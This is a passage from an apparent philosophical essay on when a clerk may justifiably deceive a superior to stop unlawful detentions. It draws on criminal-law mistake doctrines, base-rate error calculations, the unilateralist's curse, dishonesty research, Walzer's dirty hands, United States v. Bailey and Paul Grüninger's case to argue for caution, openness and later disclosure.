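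Vera could not plead self-defense to a charge of making a false report, because that defense covers only force. She would have to rely on something like duress, and her belief would have to be reasonable. Even if it were, she would probably fail, because duress requires a threat of death or serious injury, not just detention.

The Model Penal Code takes a middle course. Its choice-of-evils defense depends on what the defendant believed, but under section 3.02(2), a defendant who was reckless or negligent in judging the necessity loses the defense against any charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough. Section 3.09 has a parallel rule for defensive force. A man who carelessly mistakes a visitor for a killer and fatally shoots him can escape a conviction for murder but not for negligent homicide.

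This compromise works poorly for lies. Crimes of deception typically require that the defendant knew her statement was false, as the Code's offense of tampering with public records does. A clerk who carelessly believed there was a threat would therefore keep her defense against that charge, and the Code has no lesser offense of negligent lying. But she has still failed to justify her lie morally.

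Section 3.09 also denies the defense to someone who uses force because she misunderstands the criminal law, for example by thinking that a lawful arrest is illegal. Vera could make a similar mistake if the memo were real but a new statute let the police hold people without a judge's approval. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that refusing to excuse ignorance of the law encourages people to learn it. *Kahan on Mistakes* describes the legal scholar Dan Kahan's opposite argument. If people are punished for mistakes about the law however hard they tried to learn it, they gain nothing by trying, so excusing reasonable mistakes gives them a reason to try.

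A civil court can hold someone liable for a mistake even after a criminal court has acquitted them. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the family of an unarmed man sued after a police officer shot him during a raid. A criminal court had acquitted the officer. The House of Lords held that an honest mistake could defeat the civil claim only if it was also reasonable. A careless clerk might likewise deserve no punishment but still owe something to the people she harmed.

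### Mistakes about values

Vera would have told the truth if she had known about the river. Suppose another clerk, Nina, knows every relevant fact. The police want to collect a lawful $20 fine from each of five residents, and the archivist will lose his job if she falsely reports that the records are lost. She lies anyway, because she thinks sparing people a fine matters more than an innocent man's livelihood.

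None of the three standards plainly justifies her lie. The facts don't support it, and neither does her evidence about them. The belief-relative standard, as defined here, covers only her beliefs about the facts, which are all true. One could extend it to her moral beliefs, but then every sincere fanatic would count as acting rightly.

Courts make a similar distinction. Under the Model Penal Code, the defendant's belief can establish that her act was necessary, but the court decides whether the harm she tried to avoid was the greater one. In *Latimer*, the Supreme Court of Canada allowed for reasonable mistakes about peril and alternatives but judged proportionality objectively.

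Nina might still have an excuse. Gideon Rosen argues that people who are ignorant of a moral truth through no fault of their own, such as someone who grew up in an ancient society that never questioned slavery, are not to blame for acting on that ignorance. Elizabeth Harman replies that such people can be blameworthy for caring too little about what matters. Even if Rosen is right, an excuse would not make Nina's lie permissible or give the archivist any less reason to complain.

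Values can also distort a person's view of the facts. Heydari Fard imagines an office worker, Jill, whose watch disappears while six people are in the room. One of them is black, and Jill suspects him because of national crime statistics. Heydari Fard thinks her suspicion is rational but blameworthy, and offers this as an objection to Jackson. The suspicion is probably not even rational, since national statistics are very weak evidence about six particular people in an office. Still, a clerk's values can lead her into a factual mistake. If Vera had distrusted the police so much that any request from them looked sinister, she would have read the memo as proof of a plot without phoning the court.

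She can partly tell whether her disagreement with her superior is about the facts by asking what discovery would make her produce the records. If she would produce them on learning that the memo came from a training exercise, she is relying on a factual claim that a phone call might disprove. If she would keep them hidden whatever the police turned out to be planning, the disagreement is not about the facts, and the quality of her evidence cannot justify the lie.

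## How strictly should each condition bind someone whose judgment may be wrong?

Vera checked her facts and still left forty people in the path of a flood. Most clerks would check less than she did, so it may be dangerous to tell them that some lies to superiors are justified, even if that is true.

### The misapplication objection

Brennan considers this objection to his own view. People judge consequences badly and are prone to anger and revenge, so if they believed they could deceive or attack officials who commit injustices, they would often do it when they shouldn't. A law professor once made a similar point to him, that letting people break unjust laws means letting them break any law they think is unjust. Brennan replied that, under a moral theory, people should act when certain conditions actually hold, not whenever they judge that they do. On this view, Vera misapplied the permission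 to lie to wrongdoers, which doesn't show that the permission is false.

He supports this by distinguishing a criterion of right, which explains what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose what to do. The equations of physics explain where a baseball will land, but an outfielder who tried to solve them while running would rarely catch one.

The reply defends the criterion, but a clerk facing an order needs a decision procedure, and the best one may look very different from the theory. Telling her to lie when the detentions are unlawful doesn't help if she is unsure whether they are. If she would misuse any looser rule badly enough, an absolute rule against lying might lead her to act rightly more often, even though some lies are justified.

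Brennan accepts part of this. He says that people considering defensive action should be especially cautious and skeptical of themselves, and that they must reasonably believe the action is necessary. He leaves open how much evidence makes such a belief reasonable. That depends partly on how often people with similar evidence are wrong, which can be more often than they expect.

### How often would a careful clerk be wrong?

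Suppose deception is warranted in 2% of the cases a clerk judges, and she judges correctly 90% of the time, whether or not deception is warranted. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| | Deception warranted | Deception not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it is warranted | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| She thinks it is not | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

She concludes 116 times that she should lie, and she is right in only 18 of those cases, about 16%. Her judgment is good, but ordinary orders are so much more common than terrible ones that her mistakes about them far outnumber the terrible orders she correctly identifies.

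The result depends heavily on the assumption that deception is warranted in 2% of cases. If the figure were 20%, the same clerk would be right 69% of the time when she decided to lie. So she needs a realistic estimate of how often people in her superior's position give orders bad enough to warrant deception, which will differ between a dictatorship and a well-run town.

If 2% of cases warrant a lie, the clerk would have to judge more than 98% of cases correctly for most of her lies to be warranted. Asking someone else is easier. If a second person judged each case as accurately as she does now, and she lied only when they agreed that a lie was warranted, she would tell about 16 warranted lies and 10 unwarranted ones, which raises the warranted share to 62%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. A colleague who has read only the clerk's notes will probably repeat her errors.

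### How sure does she have to be?

A 16% chance of being right is sometimes high enough. Let B be the benefit of a warranted deception and C the cost of an unwarranted one, each compared with the best honest option. If p is the probability that the deception is warranted, the clerk can expect to gain pB and lose (1 − p)C, so she breaks even when p = C/(B + C).

If B and C are equal, she must be at least 50% sure. Vera needed to be 90% sure because a warranted lie would have done only 3 units more good than phoning the residents, while a mistaken one would have done 27 units of harm. But if a warranted lie would save the residents from 12 units of harm and a mistaken one would do only 1, the break-even point is 1/13, or about 8%. A clerk with a 16% chance of being right could then tell the lie, even though she would probably be mistaken.

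She is likely to misuse this formula by entering the 90% she associates with her own judgment instead of 16%. She may also set C too low, since lost trust is easy to overlook. If her superior is not liable to be deceived, C must also include the infringement of his rights, with the extra weight that a lesser-evil justification requires.

### The unilateralist's curse

Now suppose that ten clerks, rather than one, see the same legitimate order. Any of them could block it by reporting the records lost, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. Although each clerk is careful, the chance that at least one of them blocks the order is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

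Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. Several people all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can carry out a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. A harmful project will still go ahead if the most optimistic person overestimates its value enough to think it worthwhile, whatever the others think. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

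The same thing happens when any one person can spoil a project that needs everyone's cooperation, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A clerk who can make the records disappear has a similar but unauthorized veto.

Bostrom and his colleagues conclude that people in this position should demand more before they act, and more still as their number grows. In their model, where a typical error is one unit, a person acting alone should go ahead if she estimates the project's value to be above zero. With two people, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

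Each clerk can be stricter without much reducing the residents' chance of help, because the others can still act. Suppose each of the ten clerks adopts a standard that cuts her chance of lying wrongly from 5% to 1%, but also cuts her chance of lying when she should from 90% to 50%. The chance that somebody lies wrongly falls from 40% to just under 10%. When a lie is warranted, the chance that at least one clerk tells it is still 99.9%. But this works only if the clerks judge independently and would all be willing to act. If nine of them are too frightened, the residents depend on the tenth, and her stricter standard cuts their chance of help from 90% to 50%.

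The clerk may not know who else has seen the order, or may be unable to ask them safely. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that she then imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and go ahead only if she thinks most would agree. They admit that this rule seems to give the wrong answer about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against him. As one remedy, they consider letting outsiders vote too. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that many of those who kept quiet had also taken part in what the papers revealed. The clerk should therefore include the residents in her imagined vote and leave out any colleague who helped plan the detentions.

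### Do people go easy on their own lies?

These calculations don't assume that the clerk is biased. If she also finds excuses for lies she wants to tell, she will be wrong more often. For example, if she wrongly approves of lying in 20% of ordinary cases instead of 10%, she will be right in 18 of the 214 cases where she approves of lying, or about 8%.

In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) tested such excuses by having people roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they reported. Some rolled once. Others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but were told to report only the first roll. The second group lied more, and their reports looked as if people had picked the highest of their three rolls. If everyone had done that, the average report would have been close to 5, compared with 3.5 for honest reports. People also judged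 a lie to be less unethical if the liar had seen the better number on a roll that didn't count.

The explanation has not held up well. Clist and Hong (2025), in *Dishonesty and justifications*, recorded both rolls in a two-roll version of the game, so they could check whether people swapped one for the other. Their preregistered tests strongly rejected the idea that people did. They think extra rolls may slightly encourage cheating, but for some other reason.

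Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, are a better guide than any single experiment. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments with 44,050 choices. The experiments used coin flips, die rolls, puzzles that people graded themselves, and games in which one player could send another a misleading message. How much people lied depended on the size of the reward and the consequences for others, among other things. But the researchers found signs in almost every measure that journals had mostly published the striking results. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that even the coin-flip studies differ too much to be worth averaging.

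Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, extracted 286 test results from 99 of the articles in that meta-analysis. He estimated that if researchers exactly repeated the studies that had found statistically significant effects, only about 38% (uncertainty range 26% to 49%) would find them again. Of the 61 articles that reported more than one result, 11 had results that were too good to be true. Bartoš coded all the results himself, which could have introduced bias, but his conclusions barely changed when he replaced a quarter of them with simulated results from sound studies.

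That warning also applies to the meta-analysis *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, which reports that encouraging people to rely on intuition raised the odds that they would lie by about 46% when the lie would harm only abstract others. This encouragement had no significant effect when the lie would harm a particular person. The clerk's lie mostly harms people she can't name, so she has reason to sleep on the decision and to think of a particular widow who might need her marriage certificate that week.

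*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments with 10,923 participants in which groups could lie for money. People lied more when their partners did, and more as the game went on. A colleague who is already helping the clerk with her story is therefore a poor judge of whether she should continue.

A good cause may not keep her from making excuses either. In a conference poster, *Dicehonesty*, Efendic, Bartoš and colleagues (2018) reported that people cheated as much for someone else's benefit as for their own.

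These experiments justify only a modest reduction in the clerk's confidence. The participants played games for small sums, and nobody had ordered them to help detain their neighbors. The calculation that gave 16% is a better argument for caution because it holds even for a clerk who never makes excuses.

### Losing outside correction

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thinks the curse is real but that institutions often contain it. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug but indicates possible side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on to the next stage of development, since many later stages exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks individuals need to worry about the curse mainly where nobody will catch their mistakes, as in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to regulate leaded gasoline.

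A complaint to the inspector, like the researcher's drug, is subject to later checks. If the clerk is wrong about the order, the inspector can investigate and dismiss the complaint. Open refusal also lets others correct the clerk's mistake. A lie prevents these later checks, because it works only as long as nobody examines it.

The difference between refusing openly and lying can be large. Suppose the clerk refuses openly in all 116 cases where she thinks she should resist. Her superior's explanation persuades her to comply in 80% of the 98 cases where she is mistaken, and in a third of the 18 where she is right. About 20 mistaken refusals and 12 justified ones remain, so she is now right in about 38% of the cases where she still resists, up from 16%. If she had lied in all 116 cases, all 98 mistakes would have gone uncorrected.

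She would also have saved six more groups of people by lying. Whether that benefit outweighs the 78 extra mistakes depends on B and C.

When a clerk lies that records were lost, the superior has no reason to explain his order, even though he is usually best placed to correct the clerk. The lie also hides the disagreement from anyone else who might have settled it. An inspector who sees a refusal in the log can ask what happened, but a report of flood damage gives no sign that the clerk objected to the order.

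Open resisters also let outsiders judge them by how they respond to punishment. In his essay for Reason, Brennan observes that people who commit civil disobedience often accept punishment because it helps others see that they mean well. Sepe complains that Brennan would turn citizens into "unaccountable arbiters of justice," while officials who betray the public's trust can lose their jobs or go to prison. Officials often escape these penalties, but a deceiver faces none unless somebody discovers the deception.

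A mistaken lie also tends to do more harm than a mistaken refusal because it usually takes longer to be corrected. Suppose that refusing and lying would each bring 10 units of benefit if warranted. A mistaken refusal does 2 units of harm because somebody soon corrects it, while a mistaken lie does 10. The clerk may then refuse if she is at least 17% sure that resistance is warranted, but she must be at least 50% sure to lie.

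### Strict rules favor whoever holds power

High thresholds also harm people. If the clerk never lies, she avoids the 98 unwarranted lies but also fails to tell the 20 warranted ones, and the people harmed as a result are already at the authority's mercy. If she must have strong evidence and her superior needs none, his judgment is presumed correct. He also benefits from hiding his reasons, because she then has less evidence to go on.

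Brennan thinks the misapplication objection gets human psychology backwards, because people obey when they shouldn't far more often than they resist when they shouldn't. In Solomon Asch's experiments, many students agreed with a unanimous group that two obviously different lines were the same length. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks to a man who had stopped responding, because an experimenter told them to continue. Brennan says that if a theory is dangerous because people will misuse it, the defenders of special immunity have more reason to keep quiet than he does.

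*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a similar case against the principle of conformity. Loyalty, the wish to fit in and the fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and a further rule would only add to that pressure. The post lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Bostrom and his colleagues concede that the curse may sometimes have done good by offsetting too much deference, but they add that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. This bias is especially likely with secret deception, because a clerk who wrongly blocks a good order may leave no trace.

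These are strong arguments against general deference, but they support refusing more than lying. Asch's students and Milgram's participants found it hard to defy people who were in the room with them. A clerk who lies avoids that confrontation, so someone too timid to refuse may lie readily. The better response to excessive obedience is to set low thresholds for asking questions, complaining and refusing, and a higher one for deceiving.

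This answer is weaker where the authority imprisons people who refuse. But authorities like that probably also give terrible orders more often, and when such orders are common, a clerk who thinks she has received one is more likely to be right. The reasoning that restrains her in a well-run town therefore gives her more freedom under a brutal government, though she should not assume too quickly that she lives under one.

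### Fixed rules, higher thresholds and judgment

A fixed rule is most useful where people judge badly, exceptions are rare, and others can tell whether someone has followed it. People do better to use their judgment where cases vary a lot and they soon learn whether they were right. The five conditions differ in these respects, so human fallibility isn't a reason to make all of them equally strict.

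Of the three conditions, last resort should be the closest to a fixed rule. Before deceiving an authority, a person should put her case to at least one independent person who is free to tell her she is wrong. In the earlier calculation, this raised the clerk's chance of being right from 16% to 62%, which is more than she could achieve by thinking harder. Even if she has to skip the official channels, she can usually consult a lawyer or a friend outside the registry. The main exception is an emergency that leaves no time, such as a murderer at the door.

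The necessity condition should require the lie to beat the honest options by a clear margin, because the clerk is likely to exaggerate how much better it would work. A fixed rule against lying whenever she could refuse would be too crude, since a refusal sometimes reveals exactly what she needs to hide. In the original numbers, the lie inflicted 4 more units of harm than refusal and averted 7 more. It would still pass if she cut the 7 by a third, but not if she cut it by half. On those numbers, she should lie only if she has good evidence that refusing would fail.

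For imminence, too, a higher threshold is better than a fixed rule. Requiring her to wait until the order arrives would make her less likely to act on a rumor, but she would have to wait even when the files are due to leave in March. Early lies need stronger support because it is uncertain both whether the order will come and whether the detentions would be wrongful. If there is a 30% chance that the order will come and a 62% chance that the detentions would be wrongful, an early lie has about a 19% chance of being aimed at a real wrong. A step the authority has already taken, such as signing an order, is useful evidence because another person can check whether it happened.

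Proportionality needs a fixed rule for one part and judgment for the rest. The clerk should decide in advance which kinds of wrong could justify deceiving her superior, since checking the facts won't reveal that she cares too much about a $20 fine. She should keep to a short list of grave wrongs that people with different values would recognize, such as unlawful imprisonment or serious injury. This excludes a few harmless lies that would prevent small wrongs, but otherwise loses little. When the wrong is small, so is B, and a fallible person usually can't be sure enough to break even. If B is 1 and C is 6, for example, she would have to be 86% sure. A flat ban on false alarms, such as an invented gas leak, also makes sense because their C is so large. The remaining harms, such as the archivist's trouble or a delayed pension, vary too much for any rule, so she has to weigh them case by case.

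The chance of success is best left to the clerk's judgment, because she has better evidence about it than about the other questions. She knows whether her superior usually checks the shelves, and she will often find out within the hour whether he believes her. She should still lower her estimate somewhat, particularly for a lie that has to last for months, because early success is weak evidence that the lie will survive an audit.

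## What does a justified deceiver owe afterwards?

Suppose the clerk's lie meets every condition and works. Her superior stops looking for the records, a court blocks the detentions, and the forty residents stay free. But her superior still believes a flood destroyed the files, the archivist has a reprimand on his record, and a widow is still waiting for her marriage certificate. If the clerk did the right thing, it isn't obvious that she owes any of them anything.

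### Walzer on dirty hands

Walzer argues in *Political Action* (1973) that a person can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. In his main example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he goes to the colony for peace talks, he learns that bombs in apartment buildings around the capital will go off within a day. His side has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order but commits a moral crime by doing so. In Walzer's terms he has dirty hands, and he can show that he is a good man only by acknowledging his guilt.

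Utilitarians reply that a justified act leaves nothing to be guilty about. They say that someone who weighs the consequences carefully and in good faith can make a mistake but not commit a crime. In their view, moral rules merely summarize what has worked in the past, so a person who rightly breaks one might even be proud of it. The philosopher R. M. Hare adds that guilt is still useful, because people who feel guilty about breaking rules will not break them too readily.

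Walzer has a good answer to Hare. If the clerk believes that guilt is merely useful, she has no reason to think she is guilty, and she will feel less guilt the more firmly she believes this. His answer to the other utilitarians is weaker because it relies on how people talk. When Hamlet says he must be cruel to be kind, he gives a reason for his cruelty without denying it. This shows that people often treat a broken rule as still in force, but they could be mistaken.

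Walzer uses another example to separate guilt from guilty feelings. Some members of a firing squad receive blanks, and nobody knows who has a real bullet. If the execution is right, the blanks spare innocent people a painful feeling. But suppose one of them thinks the condemned man is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he can't have taken that belief very seriously. The clerk's feelings are an equally poor guide to what she owes, because the archivist will still have the reprimand even if she stops thinking about him.

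In a footnote, Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a "duty to make reparations." Such a duty is easier to accept than the claim that she is guilty of a crime. The clerk can owe the archivist something because her choice left him worse off, even if she would make the same choice again.

### Nathan's objection and a reply

Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2024), in *Policing, undercover policing and ‘dirty hands’*, quote Nathan's reasons for rejecting dirty hands as a model for undercover policing. If undercover officers necessarily wrong people, the public will correctly feel that wrongdoing is central to police work. Officers who accept this view of themselves may also become more secretive, whereas those who think their work is legitimate will find it easier to justify in public. Nathan has since accepted that some undercover work involves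 dirty hands.

Hill and his colleagues reply that Nathan's objection applies to only some versions of the model. They adapt three versions from the philosopher János Kis and test them on entrapment, in which the police induce someone to commit a crime so they can prosecute him. In one British case, officers posing online as "Abu Yusuf" drew a man into what he thought was a purchase of weapons and a bomb.

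| Version | The deceiver's act | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tragic | Wrong, as any alternative would have been | Guilt |
| Residue | Right, but at the cost of another duty | A duty to repair the harm |
| Dirty | Right, but still morally bad | The badness of the act |

The tragic version suits people who cannot escape a terrible choice, such as the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a Nazi doctor forces to choose which of her two children will die. But police officers choose their work and can usually decline to set a trap. The problem with the residue version is that if the officer repairs the harm, nothing remains to make his hands dirty, and if the harm is irreparable, he can't have a duty to repair it. Hill and colleagues therefore favor the third version, on which entrapping someone can be right but still bad because of how it treats him. They argue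 that Nathan's main objection fails because the officer does nothing wrong, and they extend this result to ordinary police work such as arrests.

This is a fair reply to Nathan, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know what she owes. The clerk can't do much about the badness of a past act, but she can get the archivist's reprimand removed. The residue version is therefore the most useful to her. Her obligation ends once she has met it, but that is no objection to this version. If she can't repair all the harm, she can still repair part of it.

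Nathan's point about secrecy also applies to deceivers who think they did nothing wrong. A clerk may hide her lie out of shame, or she may feel innocent and see nothing to report. Her duty to disclose the lie therefore can't depend on whether she feels guilty.

### What the clerk might owe, and to whom

A superior who knowingly took part in the plan was liable to be deceived, so the clerk owes him no apology and no payment for the day he spent searching. But the superior's liability ended when the threat did, so he now has the same claim as anyone else not to be deceived about the records. The archivist and the widow were never liable to any harm, so they have had claims against the clerk from the start.

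| Form of accountability | What the clerk would do | Can she do it while the lie is secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell those who rely on the lie that it is false | No |
| Explanation | Give her reasons and answer questions about them | Only to someone who will keep the secret |
| Compensation | Make up the losses of the archivist and the widow | In part |
| Accepting punishment | Submit to a penalty for what she did | No |
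| Seeking ratification | Ask a competent body to approve or condemn the lie | Only if that body can meet in secret |

A person who refuses openly can begin all of this the same day, since her superior already knows what she did, but a deceiver has to postpone nearly all of it while the lie stays hidden. The clerk could send the widow money anonymously, but she can't clear the archivist's name without revealing that someone else was responsible for the missing files.

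The clerk might try to avoid confessing by pretending to find the records behind a cabinet. Her superior would then have a true belief about the files, and the widow would get her certificate. But the clerk would have told a second lie, this time only to protect herself, and the archivist would look even more careless than before. If the files can safely reappear, the clerk should also admit that the archivist did not lose them.

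### When the necessity ends

Criminal law has a rule for people who break the law in an emergency and then fail to put things right. In August 1976, four prisoners escaped from the District of Columbia jail and stayed at large for between one and three and a half months before the authorities recaptured them. At their trials, some of them offered evidence that guards had beaten them, threatened to kill them and left fires to burn in the cellblock. One, Ralph Walker, said he had epilepsy and had not received proper treatment.

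In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that escaped prisoners who plead duress or necessity must offer evidence of a genuine effort to surrender "as soon as the claimed duress or necessity had lost its coercive force." Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that escape is a continuing offense, so the men had to account for their whole absence. Vague statements about good intentions were not enough. The Court did not decide whether the jail conditions could justify the escape.

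Walker came closest. He testified that he had phoned the FBI three times, and that an agent had promised not to harm him but could not promise to keep him out of the same jail. He said he last called in mid-October, and the authorities caught him in December. Justice Stevens thought two months without another attempt was too long.

Justice Blackmun, in dissent, questioned whether the necessity had ended. Conditions in the jail "continue unabated," he wrote, so a prisoner who surrendered would return to the danger he had fled.

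A lie, like an escape, continues after the act that begins it. The clerk's superior goes on relying on what she told him, and she could correct him on any later day. She therefore needs a reason for as long as she leaves him deceived. Otherwise, a justification for delaying one order would permit her to keep public records hidden forever.

Blackmun's objection applies to her too. If the court has only suspended the detentions for six months, her superior could use the records once the suspension ended, so she shouldn't tell him yet. But she may be able to tell someone else, just as a prisoner could offer to surrender to officials who would send him to a different jail. An independent inspector or a judge could hear her reasons and decide how long the files should stay hidden. She must tell a safe listener as soon as she can find one, and must tell her superior once doing so would no longer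 seriously endanger the residents.

The clerk will be tempted to think that it is never the right time to disclose. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) describes a similar problem in British government. Ministers used a power meant for exceptional cases to veto the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner, who regulates access to official records, warned that the most significant minutes would always seem exceptional and might stay secret for thirty years. The clerk can guard against this by leaving a signed account with a lawyer and fixing a date for its release. She should let someone else decide whether there is good reason to postpone it.

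The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson suggest that government officials can admit they are keeping a secret and explain why, without revealing its contents, so that citizens can debate whether the secrecy is necessary. This wouldn't work for the clerk, because if she announced that she had misled her superior about something, he would search the archive. But an adviser who received confidential accounts from many clerks could publish how many he received each year.

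### Permission beforehand and judgment afterwards

Confessing to a competent body is different from asking its permission in advance. The Israeli Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1999, when it ruled on physical methods, such as violent shaking, that the country's security service used to interrogate suspects. It held that necessity could not authorize such methods in advance, but that an interrogator facing criminal charges might still plead necessity at trial.

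The legal scholar Oren Gross has proposed something similar for emergencies in general. As Mokrosinska reports, he would keep emergency measures outside the law and let the public judge them afterwards. The public might excuse an illegal act or, in effect, endorse it. But the public can judge only what it knows about, so the proposal depends on officials admitting what they did.

Suppose an official who acted illegally has a 60% chance of winning approval and faces a penalty of 10 units if he doesn't. If he comes forward, his expected penalty is 0.4 × 10, or 4 units, which gives him some reason to act only when his case is strong. If he conceals the act and has a 10% chance of being caught, his expected penalty is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4 units. Later judgment therefore does little to restrain a deceiver who doesn't plan to confess.

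Mokrosinska explains why an authority might refuse permission for an act and later be glad that someone did it. She argues that legitimate authority rests on reasons that can be stated in advance as rules. Necessity doesn't fit such rules, because any list of emergencies may leave out the next one, and officials allowed to break rules when necessary can claim that they need to depart from the list too. So she concludes that necessity can't legitimate government secrets, such as Poland's refusal to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there. But such an act may still be vindicated, a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen. A vindicated act remains unjustified, but people looking back have no reason, all things considered, to regret it.

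She also relies on Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, who argue that a rule permitting torture in extreme cases would corrupt officials' thinking, leading them to consider torture in cases where it should never have occurred to them. A registry manual with a chapter on when to lie to one's superior could have a similar effect, though a lie about some files is much less terrible than torture.

The distinction helps describe the clerk's position in the registry. However good her reasons, she can't claim that the registry authorized her lie, though her colleagues may still be glad she told it if the residents go free. The distinction is less convincing as an account of whether she acted rightly. She had her reasons before she lied, and they would apply to any clerk who faced the same order and had no honest way to stop it. They therefore look much more like a general principle than Harel and Sharon's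 view allows.

Vindication also depends heavily on results. Otto, who believed an unreliable neighbor and happened to be right, would be easier to vindicate than Vera, who checked her evidence and was wrong. Walzer criticizes Maurice Merleau-Ponty's similar view that a political crime is justified if the hoped-for good arrives. Walzer replies that outcomes have many causes and that "history has no powers of absolution." Anyone judging the clerk should consider what she knew when she lied as well as how things turned out.

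### Paul Grüninger

Paul Grüninger, the police captain who backdated refugees' papers, commanded the police in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. Switzerland closed its border in August 1938, as growing numbers of people tried to escape Nazi rule. *Menschlichkeit an der Grenze*, a chapter published by the canton of Lucerne, credits him with saving more than 2,000 people against his instructions. The Independent's *Rescuer cleared* puts the number at up to 3,000 Jews.

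According to the Staatsarchiv St.Gallen's *Paul Grüninger*, the cantonal government suspended Grüninger on March 31, 1939, and dismissed him without notice on May 12, so he lost all claims to his salary. On December 23, 1940, the district court convicted him of breach of official duty and forging documents. It fined him 300 francs and ordered him to pay about 1,000 francs in costs. He lived in poverty until his death in 1972.

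Supporters tried to clear Grüninger's name from 1968 onward, but the cantonal government resisted for decades, as *Justice for Captain Paul Grüninger* recounts. Gschwend (2014), in *Rehabilitation of "offenders"*, distinguishes his political rehabilitation by the government in 1993 from his legal rehabilitation by the district court in 1995. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that five judges of the court that had convicted him acquitted him. His daughter said it had taken 55 years.

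Grüninger fits Walzer's picture badly. He insisted that he had acted from honorable motives, both as a human being and as an official, which doesn't sound like a confession of a moral crime. Few people would think better of him if he had felt guilty about the false dates. The authorities he deceived wanted accurate dates so that they could turn away people in mortal danger, which weakened their claim to the truth. What a deceiver owes afterwards, if anything, must depend on whom the deception wronged, and it is hard to name anyone Grüninger wronged.

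Grüninger's case also shows how much later judgment depends on who is judging. The court condemned the forgeries in 1940 and acquitted him of the same acts in 1995. *Justice for Captain Paul Grüninger* argues that political interests influenced and manipulated both proceedings. If a deceiver asks others to approve her actions afterwards, their verdict may therefore reflect the politics of the day more than whether she was right.

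*United States v. Bailey* requires escaped prisoners who plead duress or necessity to try to surrender once the threat has ended. A similar duty would have made little sense in 1939 for Paul Grüninger, the St. Gallen police commander who backdated refugees' entry papers. The true dates would have shown which refugees had arrived after the border closed, and the authorities might have expelled them. Even if he owed the canton an honest account, he didn't owe it until the refugees were safe.

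### Does a duty to disclose punish the conscientious?

A duty to disclose seems to burden the wrong people, because a clerk who hid a file for a bribe will ignore it and only clerks with a conscience will suffer. Disclosure may also expose the people the deception protected. If a superior learns that a clerk lied to save forty residents, he may look more closely at those residents and at anyone who helped her.

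The danger to the residents is a reason to delay disclosure or to disclose to someone else, and that danger can last a lifetime. If the police who planned the detentions are still in power and no independent body exists, the clerk has no duty to confess to them. She can still write down what happened for someone to read later.

The danger to the clerk herself has less force, because she can owe people the truth without owing anyone her suffering. Walzer is attracted to the view he finds in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill for a just cause and then accept execution. He compares them to civil disobedients who accept their punishment. But Camus's assassins are executed by the despotic government they are fighting. If the clerk accepted prison from the officials who had planned the detentions, she would help them frighten the next clerk into obeying. She has reason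 to accept a penalty only from a body that would judge her reasons fairly.

A decent institution can also reduce the penalty for people who confess. In the earlier example, the official expected to lose 4 units by confessing and 0.4 by keeping quiet. If the institution cut the penalty for confessing to a tenth, he would expect to lose no more by confessing than by keeping quiet. It shouldn't abolish the penalty, since people might then lie freely and confess afterwards. But reprimanding a clerk who promptly reports her own lie, and dismissing one who conceals it, would give conscientious people less reason to hide what they did.

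None of this reduces what the clerk owes the archivist, and his claim may become urgent before she can safely tell her superior. Suppose the registry plans to dismiss him next week for losing the files. If she can clear him by telling the inspector in confidence, she must do so, even if she loses her job. If only a public confession would save him, and that confession would send the residents to prison, she may have to stay silent. She would then owe him his lost wages as well as his good name, and she should start paying what she can before he knows why.
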